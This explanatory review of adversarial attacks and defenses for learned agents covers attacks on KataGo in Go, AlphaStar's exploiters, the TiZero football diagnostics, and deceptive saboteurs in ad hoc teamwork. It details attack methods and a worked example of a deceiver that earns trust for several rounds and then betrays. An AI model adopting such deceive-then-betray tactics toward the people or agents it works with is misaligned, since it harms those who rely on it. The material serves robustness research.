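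The defense used about 80 times the compute to almost double the compute an attacker needed. The defender used about 2 billion steps in total, while the attacker needed at most 30 million.

Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while the average attacker against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. By that measure self-play looks more robust, though Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against a self-play agent is just less stable. Self-play agents also varied a lot, with some easy to beat and others quite hard, while training against a population gave more predictable results.

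Czempin and Gleave argue that a defense like this can be worth having, because a defender may be able to limit how often outsiders can play against the agent, and many attackers have small budgets. They don't expect it to stop a government. For a hidden saboteur, the relevant limit is how much it could practice against this particular team, and some saboteurs could get almost no practice.

### Why two opponents were enough in Simple Push

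In the second game, Simple Push, two players move around a plane with two landmarks, and only one player knows which landmark is the real target. Each player wants to be near the target and wants the other to be far from it, so the informed player could mislead its rival by heading for the decoy.

Yet attackers playing the informed side could not beat self-play agents until Czempin and Gleave added a channel to the game that let players send each other meaningless symbols. With 50 symbols to choose from, these attackers achieved almost twice the normal return, but with fewer than 25 they failed. The symbols have no effect on the game, and an ideal player would ignore them. Bluffing with movement alone evidently wasn't enough, so the successful attack looks more like confusion than deception. The result also suggests that agents that communicate may be vulnerable to messages they should ignore.

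Training the uninformed player against two opponents removed most of this weakness. New attackers then needed at least as much training as the player to outperform its training opponents, and twice as much gave them only a modest advantage. Training against 4, 8 or 16 opponents worked no better than training against two.

Czempin and Gleave offer two reasons. The game has only a handful of broad strategies, so a second opponent may already cover most of the important ones, and slightly more variety may be enough to remove the vulnerability that the channel created. A plausible mechanism is that an agent with a single opponent can learn to react to that opponent's symbols. When two opponents use the symbols differently, those reactions stop helping, and the agent learns to ignore the channel.

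Players in Laser Tag can move and ambush each other in more varied ways, which would explain why larger populations kept helping there. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many high-level strategies a game has than on how many situations can arise in it. If so, a game played in ordinary language could need a very large population, because people can mislead each other in many more ways with words than by walking toward the wrong landmark.

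### AlphaStar and its exploiters

The best-known use of a population is older than these experiments. In 2019 the company DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in what it called a *league*. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds of agent:

- *Main agents* try to beat everyone, including frozen copies of all earlier players.
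- *Main exploiters* play against the main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

The exploiters regularly restart from an earlier policy, which keeps them from settling into one style. They don't have to beat every possible opponent. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares them to a friend who helps someone practice by exposing that person's flaws.

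The main agents also chose opponents unevenly. In much of its training, main agent $A$ met past player $B$ with probability proportional to

$$\big(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^p$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. Take three opponents that $A$ beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. An even draw would give each of them a third of the games. With $p = 2$, they get about 1%, 28% and 71%. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to max-min training. It matters because an exploit is a strong but rare strategy, and an agent that trains for its average result against a large, even mixture can afford to ignore it.

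In a smaller-scale comparison, adding main exploiters raised the rating of AlphaStar's main agents from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Its main agents also improved over time against held-out opponents that had learned to follow particular human strategies, and AlphaStar was eventually rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

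This success has two limitations. Much of the league's variety came from people, because its agents started by imitating human games and some of their rewards encouraged them to keep using human strategies. DeepMind thought agents had almost no chance of finding successful strategies in so large a game without such knowledge. Designers have no comparable collection of examples for a new form of deception. The online matches are also weak evidence of how AlphaStar would fare against determined attackers, because it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues state that these matches didn't directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

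How thoroughly a league finds weaknesses depends on how well its exploiters search for them. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a particular goal and reports that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

### A proof with one attacker

Like a population of opponents, a single attacker that learns much faster than the agent can keep the agent from adapting to one opponent's habits. Liu and colleagues use such an attacker in the defense they proved to converge. In the idealized version, the attacker computes a complete best response, the agent takes one small step to improve against it, and the attacker responds again. In the practical version, both sides make ordinary updates, but the attacker's steps are far larger.

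Write $\pi_t$ for the agent's policy after $t$ updates. For any tolerance $\delta$, the theorem says that with enough updates $T$,

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{\rho} J(\pi_t, \rho) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi} \min_{\rho} J(\pi, \rho) - \delta$$

On average over training, the agent's worst case comes within $\delta$ of the best worst case any policy could have. The worst case here is the minimum over every attacker within the chosen budget.

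The conditions are strict:

- Each policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, not a neural network.
- Both players see the full state of the game. The attacker therefore has no private facts to lie about.
- The game's starting positions must give reasonable coverage of the states that play can reach. Liu and colleagues measure this with a "mismatch coefficient", which has to be finite.
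- The guarantee is for the average over training, so the method outputs a policy drawn at random from the training history. They say that known techniques can extend the proof to the final policy.

The required difference in speed is also large. The attacker's step size shrinks in proportion to $\delta^4$ and the agent's in proportion to $\delta^8$. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of $\delta = 0.1$ makes the attacker's steps 10,000 times the size of the agent's. The number of updates needed grows with the number of states, and a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states.

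Liu and colleagues then tested the method in settings where the proof doesn't apply. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game with hidden cards, they could calculate exploitability, and it fell fastest and furthest when the attacker computed exact best responses. In simulated sumo, they trained fresh attackers against the finished agents. Those attackers did worse against the agent trained with a single fast-learning opponent than against agents from self-play, from training at equal speeds, or from fictitious play, which uses a mixture of past policies as the opponent.

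However, the single attacker changes its strategy whenever the agent fixes a weakness, so the agent faces a long sequence of different strategies over a training run. Gleave and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their runner against an attacker that never changed.

### Variety or strength?

Training against a population of adversaries could help just because a population is more likely to contain a strong one, even if the variety among its members adds no protection. Vinitsky and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. If one training run in three produces a strong adversary, three runs have a 70% chance of producing at least one, and five runs have an 87% chance.

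Some of the evidence counts against the idea that a single strong opponent explains the benefit of training against many. In Laser Tag, robustness generally kept increasing up to 80 opponents. If the agent divided its games evenly, it faced the strongest of those 80 in only about one game in 80, so it is hard to see how that opponent alone could account for the gain. The fallen blocker was strong against Gleave and colleagues' runner, yet training against it alone gave no protection from the next attacker.

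A "strong" opponent can also mean one that plays well overall or one that beats a particular agent. AlphaStar's exploiters could be poor players overall, as long as they beat the current main agent. The fallen blocker was useless against a runner that couldn't see it. Training seems to help when the opponent can beat the agent as it currently plays. A varied population is one way to have such an opponent available at each stage of training, and Liu and colleagues' fast learner is another.

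*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the two explanations harder to separate. It trains eight policies at once and pushes their behavior apart. In the submarine game Seaquest, every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. In four out of five runs, the best policy from the varied population worked just below the surface and outscored all the independent ones. A researcher who makes adversaries more varied may therefore also make them stronger without intending to.

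Other results from 2026 favor variety but come from easier tests. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, *PopGen* (2026) trained agents with between one and eight types of partner, and adding the fourth type raised performance with new partners by 34%. None of the partners was an adversary, so the gain can't come from happening to include a strong one. The paper's explanation is that a larger population is more likely to include someone who resembles the next partner, but a saboteur who wants to succeed will avoid resembling anyone the team has trained with.

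*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a study of simulated driving, divided the range of possible internal states of its agents' networks into 8,000 cells. Agents trained in an adversarial arms race visited 35.7% of them, compared with 19.3% for the baseline. This fits Gleave and colleagues' finding that attackers push a victim's network into unusual states, because a network that has been in more states has fewer unusual ones left. The paper attributes its agents' better performance in new situations directly to this wider range, but the comparison can't establish that because the arms race also changed other things about the agents.

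Adding opponents to the training population can also lower the quality of each one. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that with a limited budget, methods that keep adding best responses have to cut each one's training short, so the population fills up with half-trained policies. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that the same problem explained why their results peaked at three adversaries.

A direct test would train one agent against continually updated copies of the strongest adversary in a population, train another against the whole population for the same number of steps, and then attack both with new adversaries. None of these experiments did that. On this evidence, variety probably matters in itself, but nobody has measured how much of the benefit comes from it.

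In cooperative games, a stronger adversary can be worse for training. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a small payoff table. One player chooses A or B, and its partner can choose E, which gives both players −1 whatever the first player does. An adversarial partner always chooses E, so the first player learns nothing because A and B score the same.

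Their solution is to allow only *rational* adversaries, whose policies would be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out E. The adversary has to exploit the first player's habits, so the first player learns to mix A and B equally, which guarantees at least 0.5 against any rational partner. Lauffer and colleagues report more robust agents in several cooperative games. However, a real saboteur can still play E. The method prepares an agent for difficult partners but deliberately excludes those that would harm themselves to harm the team.

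### Familiar opponents in unfamiliar positions

Training against varied opponents still leaves an agent vulnerable if those opponents always lead it into the same situations. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues showed this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) using TiZero, which controls a team in simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days, largely through self-play, and had beaten earlier programs by a wide margin.

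Their search method, MADRID, doesn't train a new opponent. It looks for starting positions in which some existing policy does better than TiZero would. The reference policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. MADRID divides the field into 160 zones according to where the ball is and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill some of the zones with random positions for each reference policy.
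2. Pick a stored position and shift the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Play short games from there, once with the reference policy against TiZero and once with TiZero against itself. Score 1 for a goal, −1 for a goal conceded and 0 for neither.
4. Subtract TiZero's score from the reference policy's. If the difference is larger than the one stored for that zone and that policy, keep the new position.

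On random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. The weaknesses were all over the field. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and had trouble with an opponent who dribbled slowly and made deceptive moves. In one example, three defenders failed to stop an attacker who walked past them and scored.

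These percentages describe positions chosen because TiZero did badly in them, so they don't estimate how often it fails in a normal match. Each score averaged only four repetitions, and a search that keeps the highest scores will keep some that were high by chance. The failures are still striking because most of the policies that exposed them were TiZero's weaker predecessors.

Training can vary the opponent and the environment together. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a separate collection of environments in which the learning agent did badly against it. The pairing matters because the hardest opponent on average and the hardest environment on average don't necessarily make the hardest combination.

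## Can superhuman Go programs be defended against new attacks?

The best Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years, but they still lose to attackers that an amateur can beat. Even superhuman skill, then, doesn't guarantee robustness. Gleave and colleagues could not have shown this with the simulated robots they attacked, which played their games worse than people would. Tseng and colleagues tried three defenses on superhuman Go programs. These made some attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply before each move, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

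Go should favor the defender. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, both players see the whole board, and the game is zero-sum, so the defended program never has to rely on another player.

### How the cyclic attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Neighboring stones of one color form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

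KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, combines a neural network with search. The network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. The program tries out those moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version needed only 64 visits to be superhuman.

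Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that wins with what they call a *cyclic attack*:

1. The attacker builds a small, weak group and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside and takes away its liberties.
4. KataGo passes up several chances to save the ring. The attacker captures all of it, which decides the game.

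For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. This is closer to a false belief than anything in the robot games, since KataGo both plays as if the ring were safe and predicts that it will win. But the attacker has no private information to lie about, and it wins because KataGo misjudges stones that both players can see.

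People can easily defend against the trick. The group inside the ring has few liberties, so an amateur would capture it before the attacker could surround the ring. The attacker also plays badly overall and loses to amateurs.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. A poster in the online discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* says a 5-kyu player, an amateur of middling strength, also succeeded.

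KataGo's creator, David Wu, thinks the program misjudges rings because its network applies patterns from ordinary groups to them. Rings are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself. In an interview that the website Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu gives the example of judging whether an eye is real. Players usually count how many of the four corner points around the eye the opponent holds. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is normally false, and its owner will eventually have to fill it in to keep the stones connected. In a ring, those stones may still connect around the other side, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive.

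### How training found the trick

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker much as KataGo was trained, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but could not read its weights.

An attacker that always loses learns little, so the experimenters first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo with no search. They moved to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough. After reaching the strongest version, they gradually increased its search, up to 131,072 visits.

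The first attacker used a simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, so KataGo lost the points for territory where the attacker had left stones. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

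That rule worked because a programmer could state exactly what KataGo should never do. Repeating the attack against the patched program led to the cyclic attack, for which no equally simple rule is available. The cyclic attacker won 97% of games against the ordinary June 2022 network at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took as much computation as one V100 graphics processor does in 2,223 days. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%.

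The same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. People have beaten both programs with the same trick, so the attacker's win rates were probably low partly because it kept predicting the moves KataGo would make.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to patch the program by starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players reported new kinds of ring-shaped formations.

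The patch worked against the old attacker, which lost all 50 of its games against the May 2023 network, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker against the new network for about 1,155 more GPU-days. It then won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings. In total, training the attacker took 13% as much compute as training the network.

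Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks that had received more than twice as much of this special training. Against the December 2023 network, they started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet found the cyclic trick, hoping to encourage exploration. This produced a new kind of attack, which they call the *gift attack*. It won 91% of games at 512 visits with 6% of the victim's compute.

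In a gift attack, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. A human player would not offer the gift. The mistake is odd because the network trained under this rule, and its input included the moves the rule forbids. The network may have learned to ignore the rule because it so rarely changes the result of an ordinary game.

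Nobody had trained KataGo against gifts, so this failure is weak evidence of how well it had learned to handle rings. The cyclic attacks are better evidence. Another attacker won by capturing rings, beating the same network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, using 13% of the network's compute.

In February 2024, the developer added positions from both of these attacks to KataGo's training. Even so, Tseng and colleagues used 9% of the compute spent training the May 2024 network to train a cyclic attacker that beat it in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This attacker made the rings larger and more elongated.

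### Nine rounds of attack and defense

A patch built from known positions covers only attacks that have already been found, so the second defense trained KataGo and the attacker in turn. In each of nine rounds, the experimenters trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's win rate stopped rising, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

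The final program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to all the earlier attackers. It could still defend against old attacks because its training data included games from every round. But the last attacker, trained against the finished program, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that attacker and all the ones before it took 26% as much compute as training the program.

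That last attacker had taken part in the whole arms race. For a more independent test, Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers that had never played against the intermediate versions of the program. One started from the version of the original attacker that did not yet use rings. This is the attacker mentioned earlier, which won 81% of games against the program at 512 visits per move with under 5% of the program's compute. The other started from the finished cyclic attacker and won 91% at the same number of visits with 9% of the compute. Both did badly when the program searched more deeply.

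The first of these attackers rediscovered the cyclic attack on its own, in a form the researchers call the *atari attack*. In Go, a group is in *atari* when the opponent could capture it on the next move. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers, explains that this attacker leaves many of its stones in atari and leads its victim to build a ring containing "bamboo joints". A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. The shape is usually strong because if the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner can play on the other and keep the pairs connected. In the atari attack, the victim eventually fills the last liberty of its own ring, even though almost any other move would be better, including the many captures available.

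The defense also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended June 2022 network won 66% of games against the program produced by the nine rounds. Playing well and being safe conflicted under this training procedure, though they would not for a perfect Go player.

### A network that sees the whole board

KataGo mainly uses a *convolutional* network, in which each layer combines information from nearby points. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which fails on large rings. Each layer of a *transformer* can combine information from anywhere on the board.

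For their third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch by self-play. At 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

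The attacker used 4.7 times as much compute in total as the transformer, but most of that went into the original attack on KataGo, and the additional training took less compute than the transformer's own training. The transformer was also fairly small and had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with 21,681 for the June 2022 KataGo. The result rules out convolution as the only cause of the weakness, but Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer or some other design might avoid it.

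A mixture of the two designs has done better on an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with transformer layers between the convolutional ones. They had the original attacker play both networks from 24 positions that already contained a ring, with 30 games from each position. The attacker won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

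Neither network had trained specifically on attacks, so the design probably helped. But the attacker had not practiced against either network, and the patched KataGo networks also beat this old attacker before new attackers defeated them.

### What the defenses achieved

In the table, an attacker's compute is the total used to train it and any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the compute used to train its victim. The figures come from Tseng and colleagues, except the 17.5%, which comes from Wang and colleagues. The attackers always used 600 visits per move.

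| Victim | Attack | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate, by victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defense | Cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
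| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic (last attacker) | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic (atari) | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic (second independent attacker) | 9% | 91% at 512 |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The defended networks did better than the undefended one at comparable search depths. The last attacker needed 7,337 GPU-days in total to win 59% of games against the program from the nine rounds at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had won 97% against the undefended network at that depth with less than a third of the compute.

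The nine rounds of training gave little or no added protection at shallow search. The atari attacker passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the undefended KataGo. However, its win rate stayed low at deeper search, where the original attack had quickly succeeded. The training therefore helped mainly defenders with enough time for deep search.

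The table doesn't show which defense is better, because each network faced a different attacker and the attackers trained on different schedules. The May 2024 network had more special training than the December 2023 one, yet it lost twice as often to its cyclic attacker at 65,536 visits. The attacker used against the May 2024 network may have been stronger. If so, the 27% figure for the December 2023 network understates how vulnerable it was.

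Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on compute. They call a program *human-robust* if it never makes a serious mistake that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid. In their test, an all-knowing observer may hand some of the program's decisions to such a person, without the benefit of hindsight. The program fails if the person could consistently and intentionally get a much better result. All the defended programs fail, because an amateur would handle the decisive moments correctly almost every time.

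### Examples or the concept?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs still don't represent the ring as a feature, despite training on many games that the ring decided. In effect, the programs learned specific examples of the attack rather than the general idea, so even subtle variations could defeat them.

Wu gives a similar account in the Go Magic interview. He argues that people can usually grasp the concept from a few examples, but a neural network needs examples of many different combinations of features. Rings vary in size, liberties, the kinds of eye they contain and the number of other groups in the fight. These features can combine in more ways than anyone could write down, so some combinations will always be missing from the training data.

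There is some evidence that the networks learned more than a list of positions. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed only by one stone, which determined whether a group formed a ring. The activity diverged strongly in a few parts of the 26th layer. Training on cyclic positions had changed those parts in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that the training altered something connected to rings in general, though it doesn't show how many kinds of ring the change covers.

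High win rates for new attackers also don't prove that a program misjudges most rings. An attacker needs only one kind of misjudged position that it can reach reliably, so a network that judged 999 out of 1,000 types of ring correctly could still lose most of its games. The diagnosis is convincing because the fatal positions are easy enough for amateurs to judge correctly. If the programs had learned the concept and failed only in complicated fights, amateurs should fail there too.

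If convolution isn't the cause, the most likely cause is self-play. A program that plays only opponents with its own blind spots has little incentive to build rings or attack them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that more varied training might succeed where theirs failed. Their most encouraging evidence is that defending against any one attack took little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect against all of them. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defense, so faster ways to generate attacks would allow many more than nine rounds.

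Wu's argument about combinations counts against this plan, because ten times as many examples could still leave gaps. In the much smaller game of Laser Tag, even training against 80 opponents only about doubled the practice an attacker needed. Tseng and colleagues also suggest changing how programs train, for example with policy-space response oracles or DeepNash, a method that approximates an equilibrium. DeepNash has learned the board game Stratego, whose tree of possible games is about $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so Go's size alone doesn't rule out using it there. But success at Stratego doesn't establish that DeepNash would remove the cyclic weakness in Go.

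Their last suggestion is to let the program keep learning while an attacker practices against it, since all of these attacks assume that the program stays fixed. This only works if the defender can see the practice games, though, and anyone can download KataGo and practice against a private copy.

### The newest KataGo networks

Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions. The improvement he describes concerns known positions, and a new attacker would look for others.

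In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released networks based on transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Those might include fights involving rings. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable, and finding out whether the new networks are safer would require training an attacker against them.

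Greater strength in ordinary play is not enough to show that a Go program can resist new attacks. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match that gave the program 20 seconds per move. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, but most experts still expected KataGo to win. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. Pelrine had beaten an earlier version of KataGo with the cyclic attack while giving it nine stones.

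## Does training with varied teammates prepare an agent for a hostile one?

Training with varied teammates makes an agent better at working with strangers, but almost all the evidence comes from strangers who want the team to succeed. A new partner may have unfamiliar habits, hostile aims or both, and research on ad hoc teamwork has mostly dealt with unfamiliar habits.

### Where good will comes in

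*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can cooperate with many types of teammate without prior coordination. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define ad hoc teamwork. The agent can't agree on roles or train with its teammates beforehand, it has no control over their policies, and everyone shares an objective. Teammates may also have their own aims, as long as these don't conflict with the team's. For example, a soccer player with a bonus for scoring might dribble when others would pass, but is still trying to win.

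The usual solution works like this:

1. Build a set of *types*, each of which is a policy that a teammate might follow. Researchers have written types by hand, taken them from students' programming assignments and, more recently, trained them with reinforcement learning.
2. Watch the teammate and update the probability of each type.
3. Choose actions that work well with the likely types.

The second step normally uses Bayes' rule. If the teammate took actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_t$, the probability of type $\theta$ is

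$$P(\theta \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

where $P(\theta)$ is the type's initial probability and $\pi_\theta$ its policy.

Each step assumes a cooperative teammate. Every type in the set is trying to do the task. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, an agent facing a saboteur will settle on whichever cooperative type looks most similar, then rely on the saboteur to do that type's part. Mirsky and colleagues note that these methods typically assume that the set contains a good model of the teammate and that the teammate's type never changes.

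Tests also assume that no teammate is working against the agent. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes teammates' goals in this field as "never in conflict", and *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) reports that the vast majority of existing work gives all teammates the same reward.

Fujimoto and colleagues argued in 2022 that the field should drop this assumption. Their paper is a short research agenda with no experiments or new method. They point out that much of the appeal of ad hoc teamwork is that separate organizations could train agents that work together, for example to coordinate several power plants. But an attacker might secretly control one of those agents. They want researchers to specify how often adversaries join a team, how varied they are and how the reward should account for them.

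They found only one earlier study of the problem, *Task-based ad-hoc teamwork with adversary* (Shafipour and Fallah, 2021). In it, agents choose their own tasks, such as foraging or firefighting, and the team may include an adversary that tries to stop them. The agent's algorithm estimates how its teammates will behave and which of them are adversaries.

### What a deceiver gains by looking familiar

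Adding a saboteur to the list of teammate types helps against open sabotage, but a deceiver can get around this defense by first imitating a cooperative type.

Suppose the agent plays the earlier trust game over several rounds, with the same payoffs: 10 for relying on a teammate that helps, −20 for relying on one that doesn't, and 4 for working alone. The list contains a reliable teammate that helps 90% of the time and a saboteur that helps 30% of the time. The agent starts out believing there is a 10% chance that its teammate is the saboteur. Relying on the reliable type yields 7 on average and relying on the saboteur yields −11, so relying on the teammate is better than working alone as long as the probability of a saboteur is below 1/6.

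With a teammate that never helps, the agent loses 20 in the first round. The probability that the teammate is a saboteur rises to 44%, and the agent works alone from then on. After nine rounds, it has a total of 12.

A deceiver helps for five rounds and then stops. Each helpful act triples the agent's odds that the deceiver is reliable, raising them from 9:1 to 2,187:1. Each refusal then divides the odds by 7, so the agent keeps relying on the deceiver until it has refused four times. The agent ends the nine rounds with −30, compared with 36 if it had worked alone throughout.

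The designers could also list a type that behaves exactly like the reliable teammate until it turns hostile. Five helpful rounds would then leave the odds between those two types unchanged, because both would have helped. The agent would react faster to the first refusal, but the earlier rounds would have given it no warning.

Mirsky and colleagues describe methods for handling teammates that change type. One lets the agent's beliefs drift back toward their starting values over time, and another uses a neural network to detect a switch between known types. Both can limit the damage after a betrayal, but a deceiver that needs only one betrayal can wait until that betrayal would do the most harm.

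### Why hostile training partners ruin the task

In a cooperative game, a partner rewarded for making the agent fail can ruin the task for both, as Lauffer and colleagues show with a payoff table. They call this *self-sabotage* because the partner also acts against its own interest in the original game.

To see why this stops the agent from learning, suppose it throws a tool to its partner, either fast or slowly. The partner can catch it or drop it. A fast throw is worth 2 to the team if the partner catches it, a slow one is worth 1, and a dropped tool is worth nothing. If the agent throws fast with probability $x$ and the partner catches with probability $y$, the expected score and its slope are

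$$J = y\,[2x + (1 - x)] = y(1 + x), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = y$$

Reinforcement learning changes $x$ according to this slope. A partner trained to minimize the score always drops the tool, so $y = 0$. The slope is then zero, and the agent never learns that fast throws are better.

The same thing happens in larger games. *Adversarial diversity* generates varied teammates by training agents to do well with their own partners and badly with everyone else's. Lauffer and colleagues ran it in a small Overcooked kitchen, where the agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. The low score came from agents standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish, not from very different cooking styles. Agents trained with CoMeDi, an existing remedy that makes it harder for them to tell whose partner they are playing with, behaved the same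 way.

### Keeping adversaries rational

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require adversaries to be rational, that is, an ideal partner for someone. With $\pi$ as the defended agent, $\rho$ as the adversary and $J$ as the score they share, the adversary's problem becomes

$$\min_{\rho} J(\pi, \rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho \in \arg\max_{\rho'} J(\pi', \rho') \ \text{ for some partner } \pi'$$

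In the throwing game, a rational partner always catches, because catching is better than dropping no matter what the agent does. The slope is then 1, and the agent learns to throw fast.

It is hard to enforce this condition directly on a neural network. Their algorithm, *Rational Policy Gradient* (RPG), does it indirectly with an extra agent called a *manipulator*:

1. The adversary trains in a separate copy of the game, where its partner is the manipulator. It tries only to maximize its own reward.
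2. The algorithm pairs the updated adversary with the defended agent and records their score.
3. The manipulator changes its behavior so that the adversary's next lessons will lower that score. This requires calculating how the manipulator's behavior affects the adversary's learning, a technique called *opponent shaping*.
4. The defended agent trains with the adversary to raise the score, and the process repeats. The manipulator is only needed during training.

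The adversary also practices a little with the defended agent. Otherwise, the manipulator could lower the score just by leaving the adversary unprepared for a new partner.

In the small kitchen, RPG found an adversary that reduced a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6 without sabotage. The self-play agent had learned a convention in which both cooks move clockwise around each other, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, so they got stuck blocking each other. The agent can learn from this failure because counterclockwise is also a good convention.

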